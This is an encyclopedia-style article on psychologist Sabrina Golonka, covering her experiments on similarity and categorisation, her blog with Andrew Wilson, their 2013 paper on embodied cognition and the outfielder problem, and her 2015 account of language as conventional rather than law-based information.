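# Sabrina Golonka: career, blog and main papers in ecological psychology

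## Training, university posts and early research on similarity

Sabrina Golonka is a cognitive psychologist who studies language, similarity and categorisation. Cognitive scientists know her mainly for arguing, usually with the psychologist Andrew D. Wilson, that much of behaviour can be explained without mental representations. The two argued this in a 2013 paper on embodied cognition. She extended the argument to language in 2015, and they returned to representation and mechanism in 2019. She began her career with experiments on how people decide that two things are alike, in a branch of psychology where researchers assume that mental representations exist.

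In *About Us*, the introduction to the blog she writes with Wilson, Golonka calls herself "technically a cognitive psychologist" but has come to reject the representational approach of most of her field. She wants to work out how to study similarity and categorisation without it.

### The ideas behind the dispute

A mental representation is an internal state that stands in for something else, so that a system can act on what is absent or distant. For example, someone setting out for a shop three streets away cannot see it, and on the usual account something in their head stands for the shop and the route. Many psychologists explain seeing in much the same way. They argue that the light reaching the eye is ambiguous, so the brain has to infer what is out there and build a model of it.

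Ecological psychologists start by doubting that light carries so little information. James J. Gibson, the American psychologist who founded the approach, explained behaviour by the information available in an organism's surroundings. Ecological information means patterns in light, sound or other energy that objects and events produce and that can guide action. These patterns unfold over time, and an observer who moves around gets far more of them than one who stares at a still picture.

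Specification is a one-to-one relation, fixed by physical law, between a property of the world and a pattern of ecological information. Take an object of width W that comes straight at an observer from a distance D at a constant speed v. It fills a visual angle φ of roughly W/D, and as it approaches, that angle grows at a rate of Wv/D². Divide the angle by its rate of growth and the width drops out, leaving D/v, which is the time until the object arrives. Someone who can detect that ratio does not have to estimate size, distance and speed and then do a calculation. (The relation does depend on the conditions: if the object speeds up, the ratio no longer gives the exact time.)

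Direct perception is perceiving the world by detecting specifying information, without internal inference. It requires specification, because if two different states of the world could produce the same pattern, the observer would have to infer which one was present. An affordance is what an object or place allows a given organism to do. A stair affords climbing to an adult but not to a crawling baby, so its affordances depend on the organism as well as the stair.

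It is much harder to see how this might work for the judgements Golonka studied first, such as that coffee is like milk, than for ducking a ball.

### University posts

She published her 2006 and 2008 papers as Sabrina Simmons and her later ones as Sabrina Golonka. She did her early work with the cognitive psychologist Zachary Estes. *Using Latent Semantic Analysis to Estimate Similarity* (Simmons and Estes, 2006) lists them both at the University of Warwick, although the participants in their experiments were students at the University of Georgia in the United States. By 2011 she was at Leeds Metropolitan University, her listed affiliation in the conference abstract *Dissociation of Thematic, Taxonomic, and Integrative Relations* (Jones, Estes and Golonka, 2011).

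Leeds Metropolitan became Leeds Beckett University in 2014, and she continued to publish from there. *How Moving Together Brings Us Together* (Cross, Wilson and Golonka, 2016) names her as director of studies for Liam Cross's PhD, with Wilson as second supervisor. The university repository's *Items where Author is "Golonka, S"* (Leeds Beckett University, 2019) lists nine of her publications from 2012 to 2019.

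Her present role is less clear. Leeds Beckett University's online psychology staff lists from April 2024 and August 2026 include Wilson as a Reader but do not include her. However, a page for one of the university's research centres still named her as a doctoral supervisor in May 2024, and her absence from the staff lists does not prove that she has left.

### What makes two things similar

Similarity matters to psychologists because people seem to use it to recognise familiar objects, sort new ones into categories and predict how new things will behave. *Individual differences in the perception of similarity and difference* (Simmons and Estes, 2008) sets out three accounts of where similarity comes from.

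The simplest account of similarity is feature matching. In Amos Tversky's 1977 contrast model, similarity increases with the features two things share and decreases with the features only one of them has. The similarity of a and b is θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A), where A and B are their sets of features, f measures how much a set of features counts, and the Greek letters are weights. A bluebird and a crow are fairly similar under this model because they share beaks and wings but differ in size and colour. They would be more similar if the bluebird had black feathers.

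Counting shared features gives the wrong measure of similarity when it matters which part has which feature. Suppose one person wears a black and white striped shirt with red and green checkered trousers, and another wears a black and white checkered shirt with red and green striped trousers. Each outfit has one striped item, one checkered item and the same two pairs of colours, so by a count of features they match perfectly. In Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman's structural alignment account, people first match shirt with shirt and trousers with trousers, then compare the matched items, so they notice that the patterns differ.

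Neither account easily accommodates thematic relations, which link things that play different parts in the same event. People rate apple pie as more similar to ice cream than to jello. All three are sweet desserts, so the extra similarity presumably comes from the habit of eating pie and ice cream together. Estes had found in 2003 that people who first connected a pancake and a spatula in a common scene later rated them as more alike than other people did. Fitting two things into one scenario in this way is called thematic integration.

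Gentner and Sarah Brem held that similarity is comparison, so they treated any influence of thematic links on similarity ratings as an intrusion. Simmons and Estes argued against treating a thematic link, such as "both turn up at dessert", as one more shared feature. They cited an experiment by Gentner and Virginia Gunn in which listing what two things had in common made it easier for people to spot differences between them afterwards, while listing thematic links made it harder. If a thematic link were just another common feature, the two exercises should have had similar effects.

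Simmons and Estes therefore worked with a dual process model, in which comparison and integration both contribute to judgements of similarity. All of this work is conventional representational psychology. In the alignment account, concepts are structured representations, and people judge how similar two concepts are by aligning them.

### Testing a statistical shortcut

The 2006 paper dealt with the use of latent semantic analysis (LSA) in place of similarity ratings from people, which take time and money to collect. Some researchers had already begun to make this substitution. LSA estimates meaning from the way words occur together in text. It starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, such as a newspaper article, and gives more weight to words that are typical of particular contexts. Singular value decomposition then compresses the table to a few hundred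 dimensions, 300 in this case. Each word becomes a vector, and words from similar contexts get similar vectors even if they never appear side by side. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Simmons and Estes first tested whether LSA could distinguish good matches from bad ones. Given a word like "cart", it scored the similar match ("wagon") above the dissimilar one ("lemon") for 92% of the words in two published sets. It was less accurate at distinguishing a highly similar match from a less similar one ("jet"), matching people's judgments 65% of the time, where chance was 50%.

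They then had 46 students rate the similarity of 90 word pairs from 1 to 7, chosen to cover LSA scores from 0 to 1. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the scores and the ratings was only .07. Among the pairs with the highest scores, it was −.38. Antonyms explained the negative correlation. "North" and "south", for example, appear in similar contexts, so LSA gives them a high score, but people do not find them similar. Without the 19 antonym pairs, the overall correlation rose to .36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

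In the last study, twenty-nine students rated the similarity of taxonomic pairs, whose members belong to the same category or share prominent features (dust and soot), and thematic pairs (dust and sweep). They gave the taxonomic pairs an average of 4.88 and the thematic pairs 3.15. LSA gave the taxonomic pairs .34 and the thematic pairs .38, with no reliable difference. This fits how LSA works, since things that take part in the same event tend to appear in the same texts. Simmons and Estes did not dispute LSA as a model of other linguistic abilities, and they acknowledged that it might have done better with another corpus or number of dimensions. They recommended continuing to collect similarity ratings from people.

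### People who disagree about similarity

Earlier studies had found a small average effect of thematic relations on similarity judgements. This could mean that everyone finds coffee slightly more like milk than like lemonade, or that some people find it much more like milk while the rest see no difference. Simmons and Estes called these the generalised and individualised models, and designed their 2008 experiments to tell them apart.

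In Experiment 1a, 68 students at the University of Georgia judged 30 triads of words. Each triad had a base word, such as "bee", a taxonomic option ("fly") and a thematic option ("honey"). The task for 35 students was to pick the option more similar to the base, and the other 33 had to pick the one more different from it. Simmons and Estes classed students who chose the thematic option on more than 69% of trials as thematic, those who chose it on less than 31% as taxonomic, and the rest as mixed.

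Among the students who judged similarity, 46% were thematic, 31% taxonomic and 23% mixed. On average they chose the thematic option 54% of the time. If each student had had a 54% chance of choosing it on every triad, more than 90% would have been in the mixed group, so the generalised model looks very hard to defend here. The students also did not seem to be sticking with the type of answer they gave first, since how thematic a student was overall had no relation to how strongly the first triad favoured a thematic answer.

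Some students may have misunderstood the word "similar", so in Experiment 1b another 35 students chose the option more "like" the base, a wording that had discouraged thematic answers in earlier research. The split persisted in this experiment and in two further experiments in which each student judged both similarity and difference.

| Experiment (similarity judgements) | Students | Taxonomic | Thematic | Mixed |
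| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a: "similar to" | 35 | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| 1b: "like" | 35 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 2a: both judgements, 20 to 30 minutes apart | 55 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 2b: both judgements, one straight after the other | 32 | 62% | 25% | 13% |

There do seem to be two camps, but their sizes are uncertain. The thematic share ranged from 25% to 57% among students at one university, and when Gentner and Brem gave a similar task to 702 people, only 11% were consistently thematic and 41% had no clear preference. Simmons and Estes attributed the variation in their own figures to sampling. The triads also force a choice, so a student with a mild preference for themes could appear to have a strong one.

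### Similarity and difference are not always opposites

The same experiments addressed an older puzzle that psychologists call non-inversion, in which judgments of difference are not always the reverse of judgments of similarity. If they were, and cats and dogs got a 6 out of 7 for similarity, they would get a 2 for difference. Douglas Medin and colleagues found in 1990 that people sometimes pick the same item as both more similar to a target and more different from it.

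Non-inversion appeared weakly in Experiment 1a and more strongly in 2a, where students chose the same option as both more similar and more different on 33% of trials (the thematic option on 24% and the taxonomic one on 9%). A student making the thematic choice might say that honey is both more similar to a bee than a fly is and more different from it. In Experiment 2b, where students answered the two questions about each triad one right after the other, the effect vanished, and every student's pattern of choices for difference mirrored their pattern for similarity. Simmons and Estes took this to mean that people prefer to be consistent when they can remember their previous answer. It also suggests that non-inversion depends a good deal on how the questions are spaced.

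In *Thematic relations affect similarity via commonalities* (2009), Golonka and Estes examined how thematic relations make things seem more similar. The theme of rowing, for example, makes boats and oars seem more similar, either by adding to their commonalities or by reducing their differences. Thematic relations affected ratings of similarity more than ratings of difference, mostly in a subgroup of participants. Golonka and Estes concluded that themes increase the contribution of commonalities. This conclusion assumes that people attend more to commonalities when judging similarity and more to differences when judging difference. The 2008 paper gives figures from a companion study that had the same pattern, with thematic relatedness accounting for 54% of the variance in similarity ratings and 34% in difference ratings.

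This conclusion is in some tension with the earlier argument that a thematic link is not a common feature. Both can be true if a theme makes people give more weight to common features without being one itself, but this doesn't explain how a theme would do so.

### Word recognition

At Leeds, Golonka continued this line of work with Lara Jones of Wayne State University. They used lexical priming, in which people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, and the size of the gain indicates how the two are connected. They compared thematic pairs (editor and book) and taxonomic pairs (article and book) with integrative pairs, which combine into a single thing (instruction and book). They used 180 pairs with no strong prior association, and showed the second word either 100 milliseconds or two seconds after the first. The amount of priming did not reliably differ between the kinds of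 pair, but the properties that predicted response times for integrative pairs differed from those for the other two kinds.

Jones and Golonka (2012), in *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations*, found much the same with two sets of items, and suggested that different mechanisms produce the same gain in speed. The paper also uses LSA, but as one of several possible predictors of word recognition rather than as a substitute for human judgement.

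Psychologists still use the distinction between thematic and taxonomic relations. *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming*, an April 2026 study, reports a smaller frontal brain response to thematic pairs such as bee and honey than to taxonomic pairs such as dog and cat.

### Moving together and cooperation

Golonka's experiments with Cross and Wilson belong to a different research tradition. They concerned the finding that people who move in time with one another cooperate more afterwards, and used a task from research on how people use visual information to coordinate rhythmic movements. In the main experiment of 2016, 66 students at Leeds Beckett sat in pairs, and each used a joystick to move a dot on a shared screen. Some pairs moved their dots in the same direction at the same time, some moved them in opposite directions in the same rhythm,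 and a control group made different movements at different speeds.

Each student then divided ten tokens between a private and a public account, over five rounds. A private token earned its owner five points, and a public token earned both players three. Each player could therefore earn more by keeping every token, although the pair earned the most when both put all their tokens in the public account. Students who had moved in the same direction put an average of 6.19 tokens in the public account, compared with 4.2 in the control group. Those who had moved in opposite directions did not differ reliably from either group.

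Cross and colleagues suspected that staring at dots had made the partners forget each other, so they repeated the coordinated conditions with 44 students who watched each other in a mirror. Pairs moving in opposite directions now cooperated about as much as the rest. In another follow-up, 22 students made different movements to a common rhythm and gave 6.72 tokens on average. How well a pair kept time did not predict how much its members gave, and how close the students felt to their partners did not explain the effect either. Moving in time with someone while being aware of them seemed to be what mattered.

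This evidence is more suggestive than firm. Cross and colleagues called the follow-up results exploratory, since they had compared the new groups with the old data, and asked for independent replication. No uncoordinated group had a mirror, so seeing the partner may have produced part of the effect even without coordination. The main comparison also treated the 66 students as separate cases although they had moved in pairs, which can make a difference look more reliable than it is.

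*Imagined Steps* (Cross, Atherton and colleagues, 2017) tested whether imagining moving together is enough to make people feel closer and cooperate more. Participants sat in groups of three or four and spent two minutes imagining walking down a corridor, either in step with the others or alone. Golonka helped to design and analyse the first of the two experiments, with 95 students in Leeds. The second had 356 participants at Sunway University in Malaysia. In both, imagining walking in step made people feel closer to their group, but it did not reliably make them more generous. The first experiment found a borderline difference in cooperation, which seemed to arise because people who had watched a video of solitary walking gave less. The much larger second experiment did not reproduce it.

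Real movement in the joystick study raised cooperation without changing how close people felt, so it is odd that imagined movement raised closeness but not cooperation. The studies used different group sizes and different questions about closeness, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against the popular idea that moving together makes people cooperate by making them feel close.

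## The blog with Andrew Wilson and the 2013 paper on embodied cognition

Golonka and Wilson began the blog "Notes from Two Scientific Psychologists" in March 2010, where they worked out much of what they later published against mental representations. The 14 March post is evidently by Wilson. Its author calls himself a Gibsonian, studies perception and action, and wants to sort out his thoughts so he can turn them into experiments and papers.

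Golonka also clearly wrote the next day's post, *The only non-representational cognitive psychologist in the village* (2010). She described the standard view in her field, that representations are data structures and thinking consists of algorithms that operate on them. In this view, people recognise a cup because what happens in their visual system matches their stored "cup" better than their stored "glass". Golonka objected that psychologists had no theory of what representations are or what they contain, and that they usually assumed representations existed without testing the alternatives. She hoped to base the study of cognition on Gibson's account of perception and action, but admitted she had "no idea what such a framework would look like".

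Two days later she tried to clarify what "representation" means, using a definition by Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman. They define it as an internal state that mediates between a system's inputs and outputs. The state must bear some relation to an environment, and the system must use it to reach goals or solve problems. Dietrich and Markman also argue that representations must be discrete, so that a person's "cat" is separate from their "tiger". Without this last condition, the definition is so broad that it is hard to say what a psychology without representations would have to give up.

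### Working in public

They divided the work according to their backgrounds. Wilson reviewed the theory and evidence on perception and action, while Golonka covered the arguments for and against representation and the state of psychology as a science. In their first reading group, she went through Gibson's 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* chapter by chapter, and he read Harry Heft's history of Gibson's ideas. Wilson gave another reason for the blog in his April 2010 post *Reading Group*. He increasingly felt that psychology had no central theory and that psychologists spent their time "chasing neat little effects".

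They had few readers at first, or thought so. *Rebooting the blog* (2010), an August post evidently by Wilson, sets a target of a couple of posts a week and adds, "It's not like anyone's reading".

Readers' comments on the blog fed into later posts. Wilson and Golonka promise there never to delete a comment because they disagree with it. In *A selection of problems with representation*, Golonka (2011) addressed questions raised in discussion and mentioned that she had endorsed representations for many years before the problems accumulated. A few weeks later, a regular commenter started a separate blog. Its first entry, *First Post* (2011), continued an exchange from the comments on one of Golonka's posts, because long replies there might have seemed to hijack the thread.

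Sometimes they asked readers for help with work in progress. In *Why does linguistic information mean what it does?* (2012), Wilson wrote that he and Golonka were putting some of her analysis of language into a paper. He asked those who knew about the dynamics of speech and the brain whether his version of it was "just plain crazy". The 2013 paper has a passage on that subject.

The habit continued in 2016, when Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein sent detailed comments on a post about affordances and got a full post in reply, *The Field is Full, Just Not of Affordances*, again evidently by Wilson. He challenged them to find an affordance that fitted their definition but not his, and that also created information someone could perceive, so that an experiment could settle the disagreement.

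### From posts to publications

In a blog post, Golonka and Wilson complained that psychology lacks a unifying theory, unlike biology, which has evolution, and physics, which has relativity. io9's *Why doesn't the field of psychology have a unifying theory* called the post "a must read" and reprinted part of it.

Golonka and Wilson then developed the argument into a paper, with Golonka as first author, after the journal *Avant* invited them to write for a special issue on affordances. They announced it on Christmas Day in *Our first paper based on the blog is out* (2012). The paper presents Gibson's approach as a model of what a theory can do for psychology, and as part of any more complete theory. It also criticizes the social psychologist Daryl Bem and the journal that published his experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Golonka and Wilson argue that a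 field with a well-supported theory of perception would have had grounds to doubt those experiments from the start. As a good example, they cite research on rhythmic movement, praising Geoffrey Bingham for deriving his model from a theory of what people perceive.

The lack of a shared theory is a reasonable complaint, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer Gibson's theory, which was about perception. Golonka herself had said in 2010 that she did not know how to extend it to the rest of cognition.

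Golonka and Wilson knew that the brain was a gap in their account. On 17 December 2012 Wilson announced a call for papers on a "radical embodied cognitive neuroscience", a study of the brain that does not treat it as storing representations. He and Golonka had twice failed to get money for a conference on the subject. During those attempts they had recruited Tony Chemero, who wrote *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, and he recommended Louise Barrett, who wrote *Beyond the Brain*. The four decided to collect papers in the journal *Frontiers in Psychology* as a sort of virtual conference, with a workshop to follow.

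### The complaint about embodied cognition

By then "embodied cognition" had become a popular label for experiments in which the state of someone's body influences their judgement. In *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013), Wilson and Golonka argue that most of this research misses what is interesting about the idea.

One of their examples is a study by Anita Eerland and colleagues, who had people lean slightly left or right while estimating quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. If people represent numbers along a mental line with the small ones on the left, leaning left should bring small numbers to mind more easily. People did give lower estimates when they leaned left than when they leaned right, but the effect was very small, it did not appear for every question, and leaning right had no effect of its own. In their other example, Lynden Miles and colleagues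 found that people swayed about two millimetres, forward when they thought about the future and backward when they thought about the past.

One of the two bloggers had already complained in August 2012 that researchers who find small effects have only disturbed the system slightly. The blogger argued that removing information that really mattered would make the task impossible. This seems too strict as a general rule, since small differences can reveal how a process works. Golonka's own priming experiments, for example, relied on differences in how quickly people recognised words.

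A better objection in the 2013 paper is that neither study's task requires bodily movement. People can estimate the height of a tower without leaning and think about next week without swaying. But nobody can catch a ball in the outfield without moving, and the movement creates information that the catcher can use.

### The replacement hypothesis and its four questions

Wilson and Golonka take their terms from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. He uses "conceptualization" for the idea that people's bodies shape the concepts they think with, which underlies the leaning and swaying studies. The replacement hypothesis is the strong version of embodied cognition, which uses body, environment and perception to explain what was previously explained by mental representations. Wilson used the same label for his own work in the Mind Hacks interview *Radical embodied cognition*.

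Wilson and Golonka argue that representations were supposed to make up for poor information from the senses. If Gibson was right that perception is good, representations have less to make up for, and the environment and the moving body can do part of the work once assigned to them. Wilson and Golonka conclude that replacing representations is inevitable once researchers accept this.

"Inevitable" is too strong. Good perception of a ball does not show that people can do without representations when they think about something absent. The paper also allows that the brain contributes, and that some solutions need internal control structures, so long as these do not contain explicit representations of knowledge or behaviour. Whether replacement works therefore has to be settled one task at a time, and Wilson and Golonka propose four questions for doing so:

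1. What task is the organism trying to solve?
2. What resources does it have, in its brain, its body and its surroundings?
3. How could it put those resources together to solve the task?
4. Does it actually solve the task that way?

Researchers should list what perception and action can contribute before they add anything more complex in the head. They should also expect "smart" solutions, the psychologist Sverker Runeson's term for shortcuts that rely on stable features of a particular task. To answer the last question, they can disturb one resource at a time and see how the behaviour changes.

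### Catching a fly ball

The main worked example is a baseball outfielder catching a high ball. The fielder stands about 250 feet from the batter, often off to one side of the ball's path, and the task is to reach the right place at the right time.

The fielder cannot judge the ball's distance accurately from the size of its image, which stays tiny until the ball is close. The ball's motion is a more useful resource because the ball slows as it rises and speeds up as it falls, producing a pattern in the light that the fielder can follow. Another resource is the fielder's ability to run in any direction and at a range of speeds.

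A fielder can put these together in two quite different ways. In the 1980s B. V. H. Saxberg suggested that fielders pick up the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, simulate its flight internally, and head for the predicted landing point. Alternatively, a fielder can run so that the ball's apparent motion keeps a certain form, without predicting anything.

One version of the alternative is optical acceleration cancellation, which works best when the ball is coming straight towards the fielder. If the ball travels at horizontal speed u and lands after a time T, its height at time t, ignoring air resistance, is (g/2)·t·(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fielder who is already standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance u(T − t) from the ball. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by this distance, or gt/2u, which increases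 at a constant rate.

If the ball will land behind the fielder, the tangent increases faster and faster, and if it will land in front, the increase slows down. The fielder can therefore run backwards or forwards to cancel the acceleration, without knowing u, T or the landing point. This also works if air resistance changes the flight. As long as the tangent keeps increasing, the ball can only come down to eye level where the fielder is, although the fielder must be fast enough to keep it increasing.

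Another version, called the linear optical trajectory, applies to a ball heading off to one side. The fielder runs so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line instead of a curve.

Wilson and Golonka look at fielders' paths to decide which method people use. Someone who knew the landing point would run straight to it, but fielders typically do not run in straight lines, so Wilson and Golonka consider prediction ruled out. They think the evidence generally favours the linear optical trajectory, with fielders cancelling acceleration under some conditions.

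The evidence counts against the idea that fielders make one prediction and stick to it. It is less decisive against the idea that they start with a rough prediction and keep revising it, since they might then run a curve too. The optical account still has the advantages that it allows for fielders correcting their errors as they run, and that it explains how they can tell a ball is out of reach. They can tell because the ball still appears to accelerate when they are running as fast as they can.

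### Robots, crickets and infants

Robots are useful here because their builders know exactly what is inside them. Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst built small robots with one rule, to turn away from any obstacle they detected, and switched off the front sensor. So a robot that met a block head-on pushed it along until it turned to avoid something else, and left the block behind. Several robots working this way gathered scattered blocks into heaps, although no one had programmed them to do this.

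This shows that orderly behaviour is possible without an internal plan, but not that animals work this way. Crickets provide some evidence that they do. A female cricket finds a singing male by turning towards the side where her hearing responds more strongly, and her nerve cells respond best to the rhythm of her own species' song. Barbara Webb built a robot on this principle that reproduced the female's search without storing the song. The robot work suggested that females respond to the start of each chirp and do not compare whole songs, and real females do set off before they could have heard a whole song.

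The A-not-B error is a harder case because psychologists had long explained it in terms of what infants know. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant retrieves it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B, in full view, and the infant reaches for A again. At a certain stage, infants make this error on roughly 70–80% of trials, and they grow out of it at about 12 months. The usual explanation is that they already know hidden objects still exist but cannot yet use that knowledge to guide their reaching.

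Esther Thelen and colleagues explained the error without mentioning objects. In their model, possible reaches form a continuous field. Seeing the toy at A raises activity at that point in the field, and each reach leaves a trace that fades slowly. By the time the toy goes to B, the traces from A can outweigh what the infant has just seen. The model also predicted that infants would make the error even when no object was hidden, and Linda Smith and colleagues found that they did. Researchers have since produced the error in two-year-olds by making the reach harder.

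Those results are difficult to explain if the error comes from a faulty idea of hidden objects. It is less clear whether the model does without representations, because the model's field retains a memory of earlier reaches. Under the definition Golonka examined in 2010, a lasting internal state that guides action looks a lot like a representation and fails to qualify mainly because it is continuous rather than discrete. The model clearly replaces the infant's concept of an object, but that is a narrower achievement than doing without representations.

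### Objections from both sides

The paper ends with a first attempt to apply the same approach to language, which drew the sharpest early response. Rolf Zwaan had co-authored the Eiffel Tower study and another experiment that Wilson and Golonka criticised. In *Catching fly balls is not reading* (2013), he pointed out that their best examples all involve something to chase or reach for. He argued that people who read *Crime and Punishment* in print or Braille, or hear it on tape, end up with much the same mental representation of the story, without any visible response. He agreed that psychologists should analyse their tasks more carefully, but complained that the paper offered no experiment on language and no outline of one.

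One of the authors replied in the comments that the paper was the start of a research programme and did not claim to solve everything. The author added that rejecting representations did not mean denying that something in the brain mediates behaviour. The author also objected to Zwaan's treatment of the A-not-B error, which had been a standard case for representational psychology until Thelen's group explained it through reaching. This point is fair but does not help with a novel. The author asked for 20 to 30 years of work and accepted that a lack of progress after 20 would count as failure.

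In *The poverty of embodied cognition* (2016), Stephen Goldinger and colleagues made a broader attack, arguing that embodied cognition offers no useful insight into the classic findings of experimental psychology and makes no testable predictions. In a 2017 commentary with the same title, Kinga Wołoszyn and Mateusz Hohol replied that this would be a good argument against a single theory, but that embodied cognition is a research programme. In Imre Lakatos's philosophy of science, a research programme has a core that researchers do not test directly, and they judge the programme by whether the theories they build on that core keep leading to new discoveries.

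Wołoszyn and Hohol named several findings that embodied cognition does not directly explain, including the Stroop effect, in which people name a word's ink colour more slowly when the word spells a different colour. They thought embodied cognition was succeeding in other areas, such as research on numbers. People who read from left to right respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right, and finger counting seems to affect adults' mental arithmetic.

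This defence gives Wilson and Golonka little support, because the research on numbers relies on the same mental number line as the Eiffel Tower study, and Wołoszyn and Hohol agree with Goldinger and colleagues that rejecting representations altogether is "a blind alley". The original criticism applies only partly to the 2013 paper, because its accounts of the outfielder problem and the A-not-B error make testable predictions, and Wilson and Golonka also complain that much embodied research explains very little.

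The criticism that the approach covers too little is harder to answer. In Saul Sternberg's memory-scanning task, for example, people memorise a short list and then decide whether a new item was on it. The list is gone when they answer, so a replacement account would have to explain what guides their answers instead. Wilson and Golonka offer no such account in the 2013 paper. They concede that their approach cannot yet explain everything people do, but see no reason in principle why it never could.

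### The blog and the dispute in 2025 and 2026

The blog was still active in June 2026, and the recent posts seem to be mostly or entirely Wilson's. In a *Reading Group* post of April 2020, he began a series on *Lectures on Perception* by the ecological psychologist Michael Turvey, which he finished in January 2026. He also discussed the book's last chapter on the Perception Action Podcast (2026). He then went back to Gibson's 1979 book, and his post *Medium, Substances, Surfaces* (2026) links to Golonka's post on the same chapter, written sixteen years earlier. A partial search of the blog, excluding 2018 to 2024, found no post by Golonka on artificial intelligence or language models.

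The outfielder remains a standard example for ecological psychologists, and Wilson's notes on Turvey's book mention it as a case of acting on the future without predicting it. Memory is still difficult to explain without representations. In *Radical Embodied Memory* (2025), Wilson calls it perhaps the "hungriest" of the problems that seem to require them, since something has to persist from a past event for a person to talk about it now. He welcomed a preprint on memory by Robyn Wilford and Michael Anderson, thought its basic idea was right, and acknowledged that his own thoughts on the subject had never been formal.

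Neuroscientists have borrowed some of Gibson's ideas without giving up representations. The Simons Foundation is funding a large project on "ecological neuroscience" whose members study how the brain encodes affordances. They reject Gibson's claim that the senses supply all the information needed for action, and they choose tasks in which the brain has to infer things it cannot observe. *Some Thoughts on 'The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience'* (2026), evidently also by Wilson, objects that this is a theory of indirect perception and questions why it is called ecological. The project differs greatly from the neuroscience that Wilson and Golonka called for in 2012.

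## How language differs from perception

An outfielder can use the apparent motion of a ball because physical law ties that motion to the ball's flight, but only the habits of English speakers tie the word "ball" to balls. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2020), in *Scaling-up skilled intentionality to linguistic thought*, quote Gibson's 1966 remark that ecological physics relates a stimulus to its source, whereas social convention relates a word to its referent.

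Words therefore seem to fall outside direct perception. Between 2012 and 2015 Golonka worked out an account of language that avoids both stretching the idea of direct perception to fit words and leaving language to psychologists who believe in mental representations.

### The bark and the word

In May 2012 Golonka compared the sound of a dog barking with the sound of someone saying "dog". The two sounds are physically similar because each structures the air in a way that is specific to whatever made it. But the bark is about the dog that made it, while the word is not about the speaker, so a listener can't understand it by treating it as information about the speaker's tongue and lips.

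In *Language isn't magical (but it is special)* (2012), she reserved the word "perception" for cases where a law links the pattern to its meaning, so by her definition hearing the word "dog" is not perception. In both perception and language, though, the learner has to detect a pattern and find out how to act on it, and acting appropriately is the evidence that someone knows what the pattern means. In 2013, Wilson and Golonka similarly replaced the question of what words mean with the question of how people learn to use them.

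A reader asked how this could work for "promise", since nobody can see a promise. Golonka answered that people use "than" and "of" well, although neither word refers to anything they could point at.

Another commenter raised a harder problem, based on the standard view in linguistics that understanding a sentence means knowing its truth conditions, or what the world would have to be like for it to be true. Most people have never heard the sentence "Vampires usually get their coffee at 7-11", but they understand it at once and know it is false. Golonka replied that it could be true of a gang called the Vampires, or of people in costume, so the meaning depends on the context. The commenter pointed out that formal semantics already allows for this by treating "vampire" as a function that takes a context and a world and returns "true" for anything that counts as a vampire in that context and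 world.

The commenter has the stronger argument in this exchange. People can understand a new sentence from its words and their arrangement, without having had a chance to learn how to use that sentence. Golonka's later paper on language deals with familiar instructions and does not explain how people do this.

### The talk in Connecticut

Golonka gave a talk on this problem at a conference at the University of Connecticut in June 2014 and wrote it up as *A Gibsonian analysis of linguistic information* (2014). She asked whether language comprehension is direct perception and whether language has affordances. Many of her colleagues readily said that it does have affordances. But the speech researcher Carol Fowler had pointed out in 1986 that direct perception requires a necessary relation between a pattern and its source, and that a sign has no such relation to what it signifies.

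For much of language, Golonka's answer to both questions was no. Suppose someone says "Turn left at the corner". The listener may turn left, argue for another route or ignore the advice. A listener who turns steers by what she sees, not by the words. The words help to select an action but cannot control it once it has begun. Golonka wrote "action selecting" instead of the usual "action selection" to avoid suggesting that something inside the listener evaluates the options and picks one.

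She also gave up the contrast she had drawn in 2012 between perceptual and linguistic information. She asked what people who coordinate their posture during conversation have to learn and what the information does for them, and the answers matched those for an infant learning to walk. On the same two questions, bees trained to look for food at a certain colour resembled people following directions.

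One commenter wanted to keep "direct" as a label for the whole ecological approach, to distinguish it from theories of inference. Golonka disagreed because direct perception explains how people control their actions without internal enrichment, and that explanation does not work for much of language. She argued that using the term more broadly would only hide this problem until critics found it.

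### The argument of 2015

Golonka (2015), in *Laws and conventions in language-related behaviors*, gave the full argument, writing alone in the journal *Ecological Psychology*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. In the strict sense, an organism perceives a property directly only if it fits its behaviour to that property using information that specifies it.
2. People who respond to words often fit their behaviour to something other than the event that produced the sound.
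3. Much of language use is therefore not direct perception and does not rely on affordances.
4. Direct perception is only one way of acting without mental representations, so language might still do without them.
5. A learner meets only patterns and the results of acting on them, whether a law or a convention lies behind the pattern, so conventions pose no special learning problem.

The strict definition comes from Michael Turvey and colleagues, who in 1981 limited the word "perception" to relations governed by natural law. Golonka also agrees with them that an affordance is a property of the object alone. She argues that the properties that make a surface walkable are in the surface, even though different animals need different surfaces. The animal's abilities matter when it perceives the surface, because it perceives in units that suit its body. Other ecological psychologists, including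 Chemero, define affordances as relations between an organism and its surroundings.

In Golonka's terms, an organism uses a pattern as law-based information when it fits its behaviour to whatever caused the pattern, and as conventional information when it fits its behaviour to something else that goes with the pattern. A spoken word is the obvious example of conventional information, but her definition goes well beyond social convention to include links that evolution or an experimenter maintains. It also means that nobody can classify a pattern without saying what behaviour it supports, as her examples show.

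| Behaviour | Cause of the pattern | What the behaviour fits | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trained bee flies to a coloured card | The card | Food | Conventional |
| A person reaches for a yellow banana | The fruit's ripeness | The fruit's ripeness | Law-based |
| A driver brakes at a stop sign | The sign | The need to stop at the junction | Conventional |
| A pedestrian walks round a stop sign | The sign | The sign, as an obstacle | Law-based |
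| A listener reaches for a glass when asked | The speaker's vocal tract | The request | Conventional |
| A listener times the start of her own turn to speak | The speaker's vocal tract | The speaker's vocal tract | Law-based |

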